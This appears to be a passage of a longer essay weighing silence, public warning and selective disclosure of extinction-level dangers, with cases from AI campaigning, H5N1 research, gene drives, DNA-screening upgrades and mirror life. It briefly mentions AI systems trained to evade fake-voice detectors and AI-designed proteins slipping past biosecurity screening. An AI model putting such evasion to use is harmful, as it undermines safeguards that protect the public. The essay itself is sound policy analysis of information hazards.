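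Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological reasons for this. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The message test did not examine these mechanisms. It also measured only relative appeal, because respondents had to pick one message as the least persuasive even if they found all of them persuasive. An extinction message could come last and still do some good, so the results are evidence that campaigners have better options, not that the message backfires.

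Other evidence in the same paper does suggest that extinction warnings have had little effect on the public. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. In polls, a steady share of around 60 per cent say they worry about losing control of AI, but they rank AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. However, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did mobilise the public against an existential danger. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was not abstract to its audience, because many people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If this plausible explanation is right, a campaign about a danger with no precedent starts at a disadvantage.

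Warning fatigue is a related worry, best studied in weather forecasting. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports research by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn suggesting that people are more likely to trust and follow a warning if it gives a probability. This matters even more for extinction, where a correct warning will usually look like a false alarm. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, there is an 82 per cent chance that nothing will happen for 20 years, and if extinction does happen, nobody will be left to confirm that the warning was right. A campaign that gives a probability can keep its audience through a decade in which nothing happens, while one that says extinction is certain by a given date will lose its audience when the date passes.

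A more political complaint is that warnings about extinction distract from AI's present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in *Nature* that called for an end to talk of AI doomsday because AI poses risks today. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines about either existential risk from AI, its immediate harms such as bias or misinformation, or its benefits, while a control group saw none. All participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

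The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and it remained higher than concern about catastrophe. The strongest evidence of distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had seen the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found a small, statistically insignificant change in the opposite direction.

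This is good evidence that a few headlines do not make individuals care less about present harms. The critics whom Bristow and colleagues describe are more concerned about regulators, academics and funders, whose time and money, unlike worry, are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats the effect on institutions as an open question. To prove their case, critics would have to show that some regulator or funder neglected a present harm because of talk of extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* examines each step in that causal argument and casts doubt on several.

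### Starting a race between states

The last fear is that governments warned that a technology could kill everyone will decide they must have it first. The obvious precedent is Szilard and Einstein's warning to Roosevelt, since the United States went on to build the atomic bomb. But they warned one government in private and urged it to keep ahead of Germany, whereas most campaigners on AI risk ask everyone to slow down.

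Whether a campaign to stop AGI development works depends on what each government expects its rivals to do. A state might believe that AGI has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, whoever builds it, and would otherwise give its builder lasting dominance. If the state is sure that its rival will go ahead, it will build too, because stopping would leave the risk in place and let the rival gain that dominance. If it expects the rival to stop when it does, stopping removes the risk. A public campaign might change these expectations if both governments hear it and each knows the other has heard it, whereas a private warning to one government would not change what it expects of the other.

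A campaign could also leave both governments convinced of the technology's power but sceptical of its danger, which would be the worst result. There is hardly any evidence on how likely this is. The Existential Risk Observatory found that its participants did not become more likely to support military involvement in AI development, even as their fear of extinction grew. Those who had become more aware of the danger widely supported government regulation. Public preferences may matter in a democracy, but defence ministries do not base their plans on online surveys. Of the four fears, this one has the least evidence and probably depends most on how campaigners word the message.

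### The case for saying it plainly

Some campaigners respond to these worries by avoiding the word "extinction" and talking about lost jobs or fake videos instead. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, thinks this is a mistake. He leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which keeps some of its technical research secret, so he evidently sees no conflict between withholding designs and warning the public as forcefully as possible.

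In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares first argues for honesty. People who argue from a concern they consider secondary tend to make slightly odd arguments, and listeners conclude that they are confused or hiding something. He also thinks the evasion is unnecessary. At one dinner where guests raised the possibility of terrorists using AI, an elected official replied that he was much more worried about AI systems that improve themselves and wipe out humanity, perhaps within three years.

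Soares also argues that measures against deepfakes, or even against terrorists who use AI, will not by themselves stop companies from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A campaign could therefore win every argument about these smaller problems without preventing superintelligence. He adds that there may be too little time to lead the public gradually from familiar worries to the unfamiliar one. He says he has watched acquaintances in policy work promote the smaller problems for years, without any result that would prevent superintelligence as far as he can tell.

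Soares and Trippenbach's team want much the same policies but seem to disagree about how to get them. Part of the disagreement may come from their audiences. Soares describes conversations with officials, and those who agree to dine with him are probably more receptive than most. Trippenbach and colleagues tested short messages on ordinary Americans. A senator with an hour to spare may well respond to an argument that doesn't persuade a survey respondent. Soares concedes that the officials who agree with him cannot solve the problem unless many more join them, and at that point public opinion starts to matter.

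Trippenbach and colleagues expect that worry about jobs and children will create demand for broader regulation, but they have not shown this. Soares's objection applies here, because a law that protects children from chatbots need not slow the development of more powerful systems. His argument from honesty has a limit, however, because a campaigner who sincerely cares about unemployment is not deceiving anyone by talking about it, provided she also admits what worries her most.

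### Why people hesitate to warn

*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants that found a pressure against warning people about risks, whereas the case for silence assumes that people are inclined to say too much. In one study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5 per cent chance of a new virus that would kill millions. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, but the money would be wasted if the virus never appeared. On a seven-point scale, their average willingness to warn was 5.25 if they could do it anonymously and 4.56 if they had to give their names.

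People fear blame most when warning about unlikely disasters. In another study, participants considered a storm that had either a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 million people or a 99 per cent chance of killing one million, so expected deaths were about the same. They feared more blame for warning about the unlikely storm, and were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to give that warning anonymously. In a further study of 500 AI researchers, respondents worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely but severe AI risk than of a likely but moderate one, even though they had to treat both as equally important to prepare for.

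The choices were hypothetical, and the effects were moderate. On average, even people who had to give their names leaned towards warning about the virus. The scenarios also left out the possibility that a warning could help an attacker, so the results don't show that hesitating is wrong when that danger exists. They do give a discoverer reason to suspect her own motives. Someone who keeps quiet "to be responsible" may partly be protecting her reputation, and she would find it hard to tell the two motives apart.

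The studies also complicate the unilateralist's curse. If everyone who knows of a danger fears ridicule, the whole group may undervalue speaking out, and its most outspoken member could be roughly right about whether to warn. Caviola and colleagues found that people are much more willing to warn once someone else has done so, which makes the first warning the hardest to give and perhaps the most useful. A warner can make it easier by stating the odds. When a predicted disaster didn't occur, participants blamed the warner less if she had said from the start how likely it was.

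### Known and unknown dangers

How far these arguments apply depends on how many people already know of the danger, and the danger from AI is now widely known. In March 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and later that year governments discussed extinction risk at a summit in Britain. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and, according to the news agency ANI, Altman said he agreed. When the people building the technology publicly call for a slower pace, a campaigner who stays silent hides nothing from attackers, investors or governments, and only removes her own voice from a debate that will continue anyway.

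A campaign about AI can still change how much people care. Most people have seen films about murderous machines, but they can know of a danger without ranking it among the problems that governments should deal with. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, more than 90 per cent did not mention AI.

When nobody else has noticed a danger, silence is still possible, and a campaign could do much more harm. It could alert attackers, and al-Zawahiri wrote in his memo that his enemies had brought the weapons to his attention. A campaign could also do more good, because the people who could build a defence are just as unaware as the attackers. But a discoverer can approach some of those people directly, without a campaign. The scientists who publicised the danger of mirror life had to decide when to go public, a choice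 that no longer exists for AI.

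## The case for telling the public and the research community

Someone who warns only a few people has to guess who could build a defence. If the danger is an airborne germ, she may think of virologists and overlook the engineers who design ventilation systems. If she publishes, anyone with a useful skill can come forward, including people she has never heard of. Having more defenders makes it more likely that at least one will succeed, just as it does with attackers. If each capable researcher has a 1 per cent chance of finding a defence within a year, five of them have about a 5 per cent chance between them, while 500 have a more than 99 per cent chance.

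Some defences also depend on the general public. In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, Hagendorff (2019) mainly argues for limits on what researchers share, but he accepts that society can develop some protections, such as resilience against faked videos, only once people know about the threat. He notes that many synthetic biologists defend openness on the grounds that other scientists cannot prepare for a threat they do not understand.

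Defenders of secrecy reply that the arithmetic holds only if a defence exists. If there is a 50 per cent chance that none does, even 500 researchers have at best a 50 per cent chance of finding one. Hagendorff's own examples include a warning that people could do little about. In 2018 Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang published a study in which software inferred people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. They argued that withholding it could deprive people of the chance to take preventive measures, but people cannot easily hide their faces. John Leuner, who later confirmed the finding, kept the source of his data secret to limit misuse.

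### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) propose a way to judge whether publishing a piece of research would help attackers or defenders more. They compare what each side could do if the research were published with what each could do if it were not. They leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth. They focus on AI misuse, but their method also works for other dangerous knowledge.

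Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on what each already knows. Attackers gain nothing from a publication if they would have made the discovery themselves or learned of it from other attackers. Defenders gain little from a warning about the one obvious way to misuse a technology, but a lot from a warning about one hidden weakness among many. Researchers often add that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to disregard this and ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. Hagendorff also rejects the excuse, partly because others might not publish and partly because restraint tends to spread by example. This advice is sensible for a profession, but less helpful to a lone discoverer who knows that a rival's paper is about to appear.

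How much a finding helps each side also depends on how well that side could use it. Readers have to notice it, understand it, and have whatever else it requires, which may be nothing or a large laboratory. The attackers who gain most are therefore those who can apply the knowledge but couldn't discover it, a position Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Advocates of silence worry about these attackers, but who they are depends on what the discoverer publishes. An insight that only a handful of scientists could have had helps even very capable attackers, whereas ready-made computer code is most useful to people with little skill, since experts could write it themselves.

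Knowledge meant for attack or defence can also serve the other purpose. An attacker may learn how to avoid a detection system by studying its design. But knowledge of how to attack is sometimes useless for defence. For example, a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help with building a bunker.

Defenders need a fix that works and that people will adopt. Superficial weaknesses are more likely to be fixable than those fundamental to the system. Detecting an attack may be enough to stop it, but some attacks may overwhelm any defence. Even a good fix spreads slowly if millions of people have to act, whereas a website's owner can change its code for everyone at once.

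Defenders have to succeed at every stage, so a warning is less likely to lead to a working defence than it may seem. Suppose a warning has a 90 per cent chance of getting capable people to work on the problem, they then have a 50 per cent chance of finding a fix in time, and the fix has a 50 per cent chance of spreading widely enough. The chance that the warning leads to a working defence is then about 22 per cent. At those odds, warning people is a poor choice if it also gives attackers a complete method, but a much better one if the discoverer can describe the danger without making an attack any easier.

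### Why software is a misleading model

Publication often helps defenders when the danger is a flaw in software. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw on their own.

Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with fields in which a fix is expensive or impossible. In 2003 a computer security researcher, Matt Blaze, showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was for each building to stop using master keys. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and there is still no vaccine for HIV. If scientists had published methods of enriching uranium in the 1960s, they would have made it easier for India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities, but would not have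 given either country a way to protect its own.

*Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (jefftk, 2023), by the engineer Jeff Kaufman, describes how differently people in the two fields behave. Computer security researchers try to break new systems, build tools that find flaws automatically, and explain their methods in detail so that others can find similar flaws. They may keep the details quiet for about 90 days while the maker prepares a fix. Kaufman thinks this approach has been tremendously good for computers but would be bad for biology, because no company can patch the human body, a specific remedy can take years, and a general one may not be possible. The caution he defends is common in the part of biosecurity connected with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. He adds that biology's older norms, which date from a time when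 the main threats were natural, are even more open than those of computer security.

Kaufman explains the newer caution to software engineers by imagining a world in which the famous computer worms never appeared and everyone who found a flaw kept quiet. In that world, cars drive themselves and robots perform surgery, but they run on software as insecure as the early internet's, and nobody remembers how it works. The people skilled enough to cause havoc prefer to spend their time on other things. Anyone who introduced today's disclosure practices there could cause a disaster.

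The thought experiment is also an argument against secrecy, because its world is so fragile only because nobody spoke up while the systems were still small enough to fix. Openness may be safest before people depend on the thing that can fail. In biology, there is no such chance with existing germs, because nobody can redesign the human body before the danger arrives, but there may be one with technologies that nobody has built yet.

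Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, and no software patch can fix people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. A program that detects fake voices might help, but using it could mean monitoring calls and wrongly flagging genuine ones. Attackers can also train their systems to evade such detectors.

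### Accidents and attacks

The case for disclosure is stronger if the people most likely to cause the disaster do not want it. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their questions also apply to developers who are careless or do not see the danger. They give the example of a graduate student who released a computer worm he meant to be harmless, but which was far more virulent than he expected. Well-meaning developers who hear of a danger can fix the technology itself, which is often easier than protecting everything it might harm.

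Suppose, as an invented example, that a new technology could cause extinction by accident or through misuse. If the discoverer says nothing, the risk from accident is 4 per cent and the risk from misuse is 0.5 per cent. If she tells everyone, most developers take precautions and the accident risk falls to 0.5 per cent, but more attackers learn of the technology and the misuse risk rises to 2 per cent. Telling everyone is better in this case because it reduces the total risk from 4.5 to 2.5 per cent.

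Publicity has divided the accident risk by eight and multiplied the misuse risk by four. Now suppose it has the same effects on a technology that is hard to set off by accident but attractive to attackers, so that the starting risks are swapped.

| | Accident | Misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident is the larger risk: silence | 4% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Accident is the larger risk: publicity | 0.5% | 2% | 2.5% |
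| Misuse is the larger risk: silence | 0.5% | 4% | 4.5% |
| Misuse is the larger risk: publicity | 0.06% | 16% | about 16% |

Silence is much safer in the second case. With these effects, publicity reduces the total risk only if the accident risk under silence is more than about 3.4 times the misuse risk. A discoverer will rarely know the size of either risk, but she may know which is much larger. A cheap recipe for a deadly germ looks like the second case. AGI looks more like the first case as long as only a few well-funded organisations can try to build it and most of them want to avoid losing control of it.

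Publicity can make accidents more likely. If it attracts ten times as many laboratories and makes each one half as likely to have an accident, the total risk rises roughly fivefold. Publishing a method is more likely to have this effect than publishing a warning, because the method lets new laboratories start work. Advocates of secrecy can reply that if only a few groups could cause the accident, the discoverer can write to them privately. The case for a public warning is strongest when she cannot tell who those groups are, or when they would ignore her unless outsiders were watching.

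### Checking whether the alarm is right

All these estimates may be wrong, and if someone tells nobody about hers, nobody can correct them. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, after finding "minimal evidence of misuse". By then, according to Shevlane and Dafoe, two master's students at Brown University had built and published their own version. GPT-2 is much weaker than the systems anyone can use today, so the alarm seems exaggerated in hindsight.

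Hagendorff is less sure that the monitoring proved much, since OpenAI and its partners mostly watched public online communities and could not see hidden or future misuse. But he accepts that withheld results are harder for others to confirm or refute, and that a company may withhold a result partly as a marketing strategy. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell a real hazard from an exaggerated one.

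Advocates of secrecy reply that reviewers can check an alarm without making it public. Hagendorff himself suggests that research organisations set up reliable channels for sharing sensitive results with one another. A few competent reviewers can identify a false alarm, and the discoverer can then publish. If she publishes first and the alarm turns out to be true, their verdict comes too late. Private review does require reviewers who are willing to disagree with her, and they are hard to find in a small field.

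### The dispute over the influenza papers

In the autumn of 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the American government, reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. This virus rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had each shown in the laboratory that the virus could become more transmissible among mammals. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The finding mattered to public health because nobody had been certain that the virus could adapt in this way.

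The board tried to separate the warning from the method by recommending that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the government agreed and passed this advice to the authors and editors, who were free to ignore it. Officials also began work on a system for giving the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them. The board was worried about an accidental release as well as bioterrorism, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012).

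In February 2012 the two scientists presented further unpublished data and clarified their findings at a meeting held by the World Health Organization (WHO). They then revised their papers. The WHO favoured publishing both in full, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. On 29 and 30 March the board met again in private. It heard from the authors, public health officials and journal editors, and considered new epidemiological evidence and a classified security briefing.

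This time the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further scientific clarification. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable anyone to misuse the research in the near term. They also thought the findings might help health officials watch for dangerous strains and choose vaccines, and that other countries might stop cooperating if the United States appeared to withhold useful information.

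The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could enable misuse immediately. They also doubted the benefits, because the virus might evolve differently in nature, and looking for the laboratory changes could distract from more important ones. Existing surveillance was in any case poorly equipped to detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread. In effect, the two sides disagreed about how much an attacker would need beyond the paper and whether defenders could use it, which are two of Shevlane and Dafoe's questions.

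*The Scientist* reported that the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, and the director of the National Institutes of Health, Francis Collins, accepted the board's new advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Supporters of openness can point out that the December compromise never worked. In March there was still no system for sharing the details with selected people, and the NSABB called the need for one "critical". Without such a system, withholding the details would also have kept them from many health officials who could use them. In *On Securing Potentially Dangerous Virology Research*, Schneier argues from his experience in cryptography that deleting technical details does not work and that computers are not secure enough to protect such data. But he accepts that some future result will be dangerous in the wrong hands.

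Supporters of secrecy can point out that the board did not endorse openness in general, since it asked the authors to leave out any further information that would help someone build a more dangerous virus. Its members also changed their minds after seeing unpublished data and hearing a classified briefing, so private review was enough to correct what the majority came to see as exaggerated alarm. No known attack has drawn on the papers, but this is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because even if publication had created a 5 per cent chance of disaster, there would most likely have been no disaster.

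The NSABB itself said that such reviews should begin early in a project, not when a manuscript is ready for publication. By the time it saw the papers, the viruses already existed. The experiments had used well-known techniques, and the board expected other laboratories to consider similar work.

### Publishing before building

The scientists who first proposed CRISPR gene drives spoke up much earlier, before they had built one. A gene drive is a genetic change that more than half of an organism's offspring inherit, so it can spread through a wild population even if it gives the organism no advantage. In July 2014 Kevin Esvelt, George Church and their colleagues at Harvard explained in the journal *eLife* how the gene-editing tool CRISPR could make such drives practical in many species. In a companion article in *Science*, they and others called for public discussion and better regulation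 before anyone released a gene drive.

A gene drive was a good candidate for openness by Shevlane and Dafoe's standards. It spreads over many generations, which gives people time to notice it, and genetic testing can detect it. The Harvard team also described how a second drive might reverse the effects of the first. A gene drive would be a very poor weapon against people, because human generations last decades. The more realistic worry was that an insect carrying a drive would escape from a laboratory and alter a wild species, and developers who knew about that danger could take precautions.

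Early in 2015, two researchers in San Diego reported a working gene drive in fruit flies. Later that year, scientists from several groups in the field, including the Harvard and San Diego teams, jointly recommended safeguards for such experiments. Advocates of openness hope for this kind of cooperation, but nobody can say how much the early publication contributed to it, or how many laboratories it drew into the field. The scientists who warned about mirror life in 2024 also published when nobody could yet build it.

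The case does not show that openness is safe for an extinction-level technology. Esvelt advises people not to think up new threats of the most serious kind. His two positions are consistent if the decision to publish should depend on how fast the harm spreads and whether anyone can stop it. Publishing before building allows time for debate, and the discoverer can still change the design or drop the project. But if the idea alone is enough for someone else to build the technology quickly, publishing early makes the danger begin sooner.

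### Who should decide

Openness can also be defended even if it makes no one safer. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* that the people who would bear an existential risk should decide whether to take it. A discoverer who keeps a danger secret makes a choice for everyone else, who cannot object to a risk they have never heard of. Cremer and Kemp do not, however, call for scientists to publish dangerous methods.

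Cremer and Kemp also expect democracy to produce better decisions. They cite Lu Hong and Scott Page, who found that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a less diverse group whose members are individually more accurate. They add that voters, who would suffer in a catastrophe, tend to restrain extreme measures. Democracies prevent famines, for example, and surveys find little public support for using nuclear weapons. Secrecy removes this restraint. They argue that in the United States the nuclear threat served to justify unprecedented secrecy, which weakened democratic control over the military, while the president alone gained the power to order a nuclear attack.

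Hagendorff applies a similar argument to intelligence agencies, which may have AI techniques that the public knows nothing about. He thinks it may be ethically necessary to speak openly about them, so that the elected representatives who oversee the agencies can decide whether the techniques are legitimate. He also warns that power becomes concentrated if only a few organisations control access to a dangerous system.

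Advocates of secrecy can reply, with good reason, that publishing is not democratic either. A scientist who posts a dangerous method online has consulted nobody, and no later vote can withdraw it. Voters can decide the rules for handling dangerous knowledge without seeing it, much as they let courts hear some evidence in private. The research on diverse groups is also less relevant than it seems, because in Hong and Page's model everyone who sees a proposed solution agrees on how good it is, whereas people who hear of a possible new weapon may disagree about whether it would work at all.

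The H5N1 dispute shows how hard it is to say which public should decide. An unelected American board, the NSABB, advised on a Dutch laboratory's research into a virus that circulated mainly in other countries. Those countries had much to gain from the information and would have suffered early in an outbreak. The board consulted international experts and took the harm to global cooperation seriously, but only its 18 members voted.

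The democratic objection is much stronger against hiding that a danger exists than against hiding how to cause it. Citizens can debate whether to allow a type of research, or how much to spend on defences, without instructions for making a weapon. The danger can be disclosed without the method unless the bare idea gives the method away, as in Bostrom's story of a nuclear bomb made from household objects. Even then, representatives can supervise a secret only if they know it exists, so a discoverer who is sure that the method should stay hidden still has a democratic reason to tell some of them that there is one.

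## Telling only those best placed to act

Selective disclosure means telling only people who can reduce a risk and are unlikely to exploit it. It may let the discoverer keep most of the safety of silence and still get most of the help that publication might bring. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish point out in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that, for some ideas, she can get almost all the benefit by telling one key researcher or publishing in a journal that serves an obscure subfield, while avoiding most of the risk that the idea reaches someone foolish or malicious.

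Gregory Lewis proposed in *How to disclose a new x-risk?*, a discussion on the same forum in August 2022, that people disclose such risks "in the manner which maximally advantages good actors over bad actors". He and his colleagues had proposed much the same for biotechnology in 2018. He expects the best choice will usually be between telling the public and telling no one.

The rule does not specify how to measure the advantage. Suppose an accident has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction unless somebody develops a defence. Telling one virologist raises the chance of a defence by 5 percentage points, which cuts the risk by half a point, but adds 0.01 points of risk from a leak. Telling fifty virologists raises the chance of a defence by 50 points, which cuts the risk by 5 points, but adds 0.5 points from leaks. Telling one gives a much better ratio of benefit to harm, but telling fifty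 reduces the overall risk by about nine times as much, so a discoverer who looks only at the ratio will tell too few people.

The advice on the forum is to say in the first message that you have a concern, but leave out the sensitive details. A member of the biosecurity team at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, offered in the discussion to then arrange a phone call or another secure channel. Lewis added that he would much rather hear about a mistaken worry than see a real hazard spread because the person who discovered it was too nervous to contact anyone.

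The discoverer can then widen the circle slowly, perhaps starting with two or three people who think carefully about extinction risks and adding more only if they find no flaw. Each new confidant adds less than the last to the chance of finding a flaw, but is just as likely to leak. Suppose the idea contains a fatal flaw, and each expert has a 20 per cent chance of spotting it and a 1 per cent chance of leaking. Ten experts have an 89 per cent chance of finding the flaw and a 10 per cent chance of a leak. With twenty, the chances are 99 and 18 per cent, so the second ten raise the risk of a leak by about as much as they raise the chance of finding the flaw. An expert from a new discipline may be worth more, because she is less likely to share the others' blind spots.

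### How software researchers handle a flaw

Computer security researchers have a standard process for selective disclosure, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the software. The company confirms the flaw and writes a fix, and they agree on a deadline, often about 90 days. The finder publishes the flaw once users have the fix, or when the deadline passes. If many companies use the same faulty code, a coordinator such as CERT/CC contacts all of them, so that one company's early announcement does not expose the others' customers.

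The threat of publication at the deadline gives the company a reason to hurry. Without it, the company could put off paying for a fix, since a flaw that nobody else knows about costs it nothing until someone exploits it.

Hardly any of this carries over to an extinction-level technology. The discoverer has no one obvious to tell, and there may be no fix. A deadline would not work either, because a government would have little reason to believe a discoverer who threatened to publish a means of extinction unless it acted within 90 days. Carrying out the threat would endanger her along with everyone else. She could more credibly threaten to publish a warning without the method, but this would do little if the idea alone reveals the method.

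*How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, another forum post, suggests ways to give people someone to tell about a dangerous idea, including a hotline to a trusted person who could say whether the idea is hazardous and where to discuss it, and a secure online forum with controlled membership. These would help people who already know the biosecurity community, but a chemist who had never heard of effective altruism would not know there was anyone to call. Whoever answered the hotline would also gradually collect many dangerous ideas and become an obvious target for spies.

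### A private repair in biology

The software routine does work in biology when the weak point is itself software. Companies that sell synthetic DNA use screening programs to check whether an order could help a customer make something dangerous. In October 2025 a Microsoft-led team including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that these programs often missed. The team tested the designs only on computers and did not make any of the proteins.

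Before publishing, the researchers told the makers of the screening programs what they had found and worked with them on upgrades. The upgraded programs caught far more of the altered designs but still missed a few. The researchers then published the general finding and withheld the hazardous data. Other researchers who want the data must apply to a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which checks who they are and why they need it. The conditions are stricter for more hazardous material.

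The NSABB had wanted such a system for the bird flu papers in 2012. It depends on the gatekeeper's judgment and on the security of its computers, which Schneier doubts. The repair also doesn't affect suppliers that don't screen their orders. But the team had a small group of companies to contact and a fix they could install before anything became public. Someone who discovers an extinction-level technology may have no such group to contact and no fix to offer.

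### Mirror life, from enthusiasm to private alarm

The scientists who warned about mirror life had no fix to offer. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things almost always use only one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium.

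Chemists at Purdue University pointed out in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life (Ornes, 2026, *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). Few scientists took notice, because nobody was close to making one. The basic idea had therefore been public for decades when the recent alarm began, so the scientists in the story below had to decide how much attention to draw to it.

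In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Northern Virginia to suggest exciting, risky projects to the National Science Foundation (NSF), an American government funder. Mirror bacteria became a leading candidate because they seemed to offer new ways to make drugs and perhaps clues to the origin of life. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute recalls that "everybody" thought the idea was cool. He later noted that nobody at the meeting specialised in immunology or infectious disease. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the NSF awarded two grants that year, worth nearly $4 million in total, to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells. Funders in China and Germany also supported mirror biology.

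Also in 2019, Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt, the gene drive researcher, to study biosecurity risks that included mirror life. The more he read, the more he worried that a mirror organism could cause unstoppable infections if it escaped. But he was not an expert in all the relevant fields, so in February 2022, over dinner outside Washington, he explained his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist and infectious disease specialist at Stanford University. He hoped Relman would find a mistake.

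Relman didn't find a problem with the logic. Back in California he consulted leading ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he knew well, again hoping that someone would find one. He says that none did and that something about the argument was new to each of them.

The circle of people who knew then widened to include those who had wanted to make mirror life. Relman worked with Jack Szostak, a Nobel prize-winning chemist at the University of Chicago, and a group that included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared in the 2019 grant. From late 2023 to early 2024 they asked experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would be an existential threat. Glass heard the argument in early 2024 and at first thought it could not be real. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first either, because the body can make antibodies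 against any shape. He changed his mind after considering the earlier steps by which the body detects an invader.

Telling the builders could have backfired if they had wanted to continue. Their agreement is more persuasive than Esvelt's because they were giving up a long-held ambition and, in Adamala's case, a funded project. But a group formed around a worry tends to keep the people who come to share it. Outsiders can't tell how severely the argument was tested without knowing how many experts heard it and remained unconvinced.

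### Deciding to go public

In the second half of 2024, the group wrote an article for *Science* and a 299-page technical report. Before publishing them, its members briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, the NSF, the United Nations and the governments of Britain and Singapore, among others. Glass says they reached the Chinese government only indirectly, and that they were trying not to "blindside" anybody. In *The Doomsday Organism*, Zadeh describes how Glass explained the danger to a committee of synthetic biologists and officials a few weeks early, on condition that nobody share it.

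Adamala, Agashe and colleagues published *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* on 12 December 2024. The 38 authors write that most of them were sceptical at first. They thought mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away, but could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms and that funders refuse to support such work unless compelling evidence of safety emerged. They also invited other scientists to look for errors.

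The technical report conceded that drawing attention to a threat is not always the best way to reduce it, but gave two reasons for going public. The first was to prevent accidents and well-intentioned development. Many scientists hoped to create mirror life, and several funders had supported them, so someone would probably succeed eventually if nobody objected. Researchers might even make the most dangerous changes to such an organism for innocent reasons.

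The second was to put safeguards in place while misuse was still very difficult. The authors thought that making a mirror bacterium within ten years would take many skilled scientists and a large budget, an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project. A warning would therefore give attackers little they could use soon, and would make funders and scientists less likely to help them unknowingly. If scientists then avoided developing a few critical components, the work could stay difficult for much longer.

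The first reason is stronger, because a private warning can reach the scientists who work on mirror life today but not a student who will take it up in eight years. The second depends on how hard the task is, and George Church, one of the article's authors, was less reassuring about this when he told *Harvard Magazine* that a sufficiently mischievous person could already make a start with what scientists had published. No one can withdraw the report if the technical barriers fall sooner than its authors expect.

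Nearly three years passed between Esvelt's dinner with Relman and the article. During that time the group checked its reasoning and won over some of the people best able to build the organism, apparently without a damaging leak. A three-year delay is reasonable when the danger is at least ten years away. If the danger had been only four years away, the delay would have used up most of the time for preparation.

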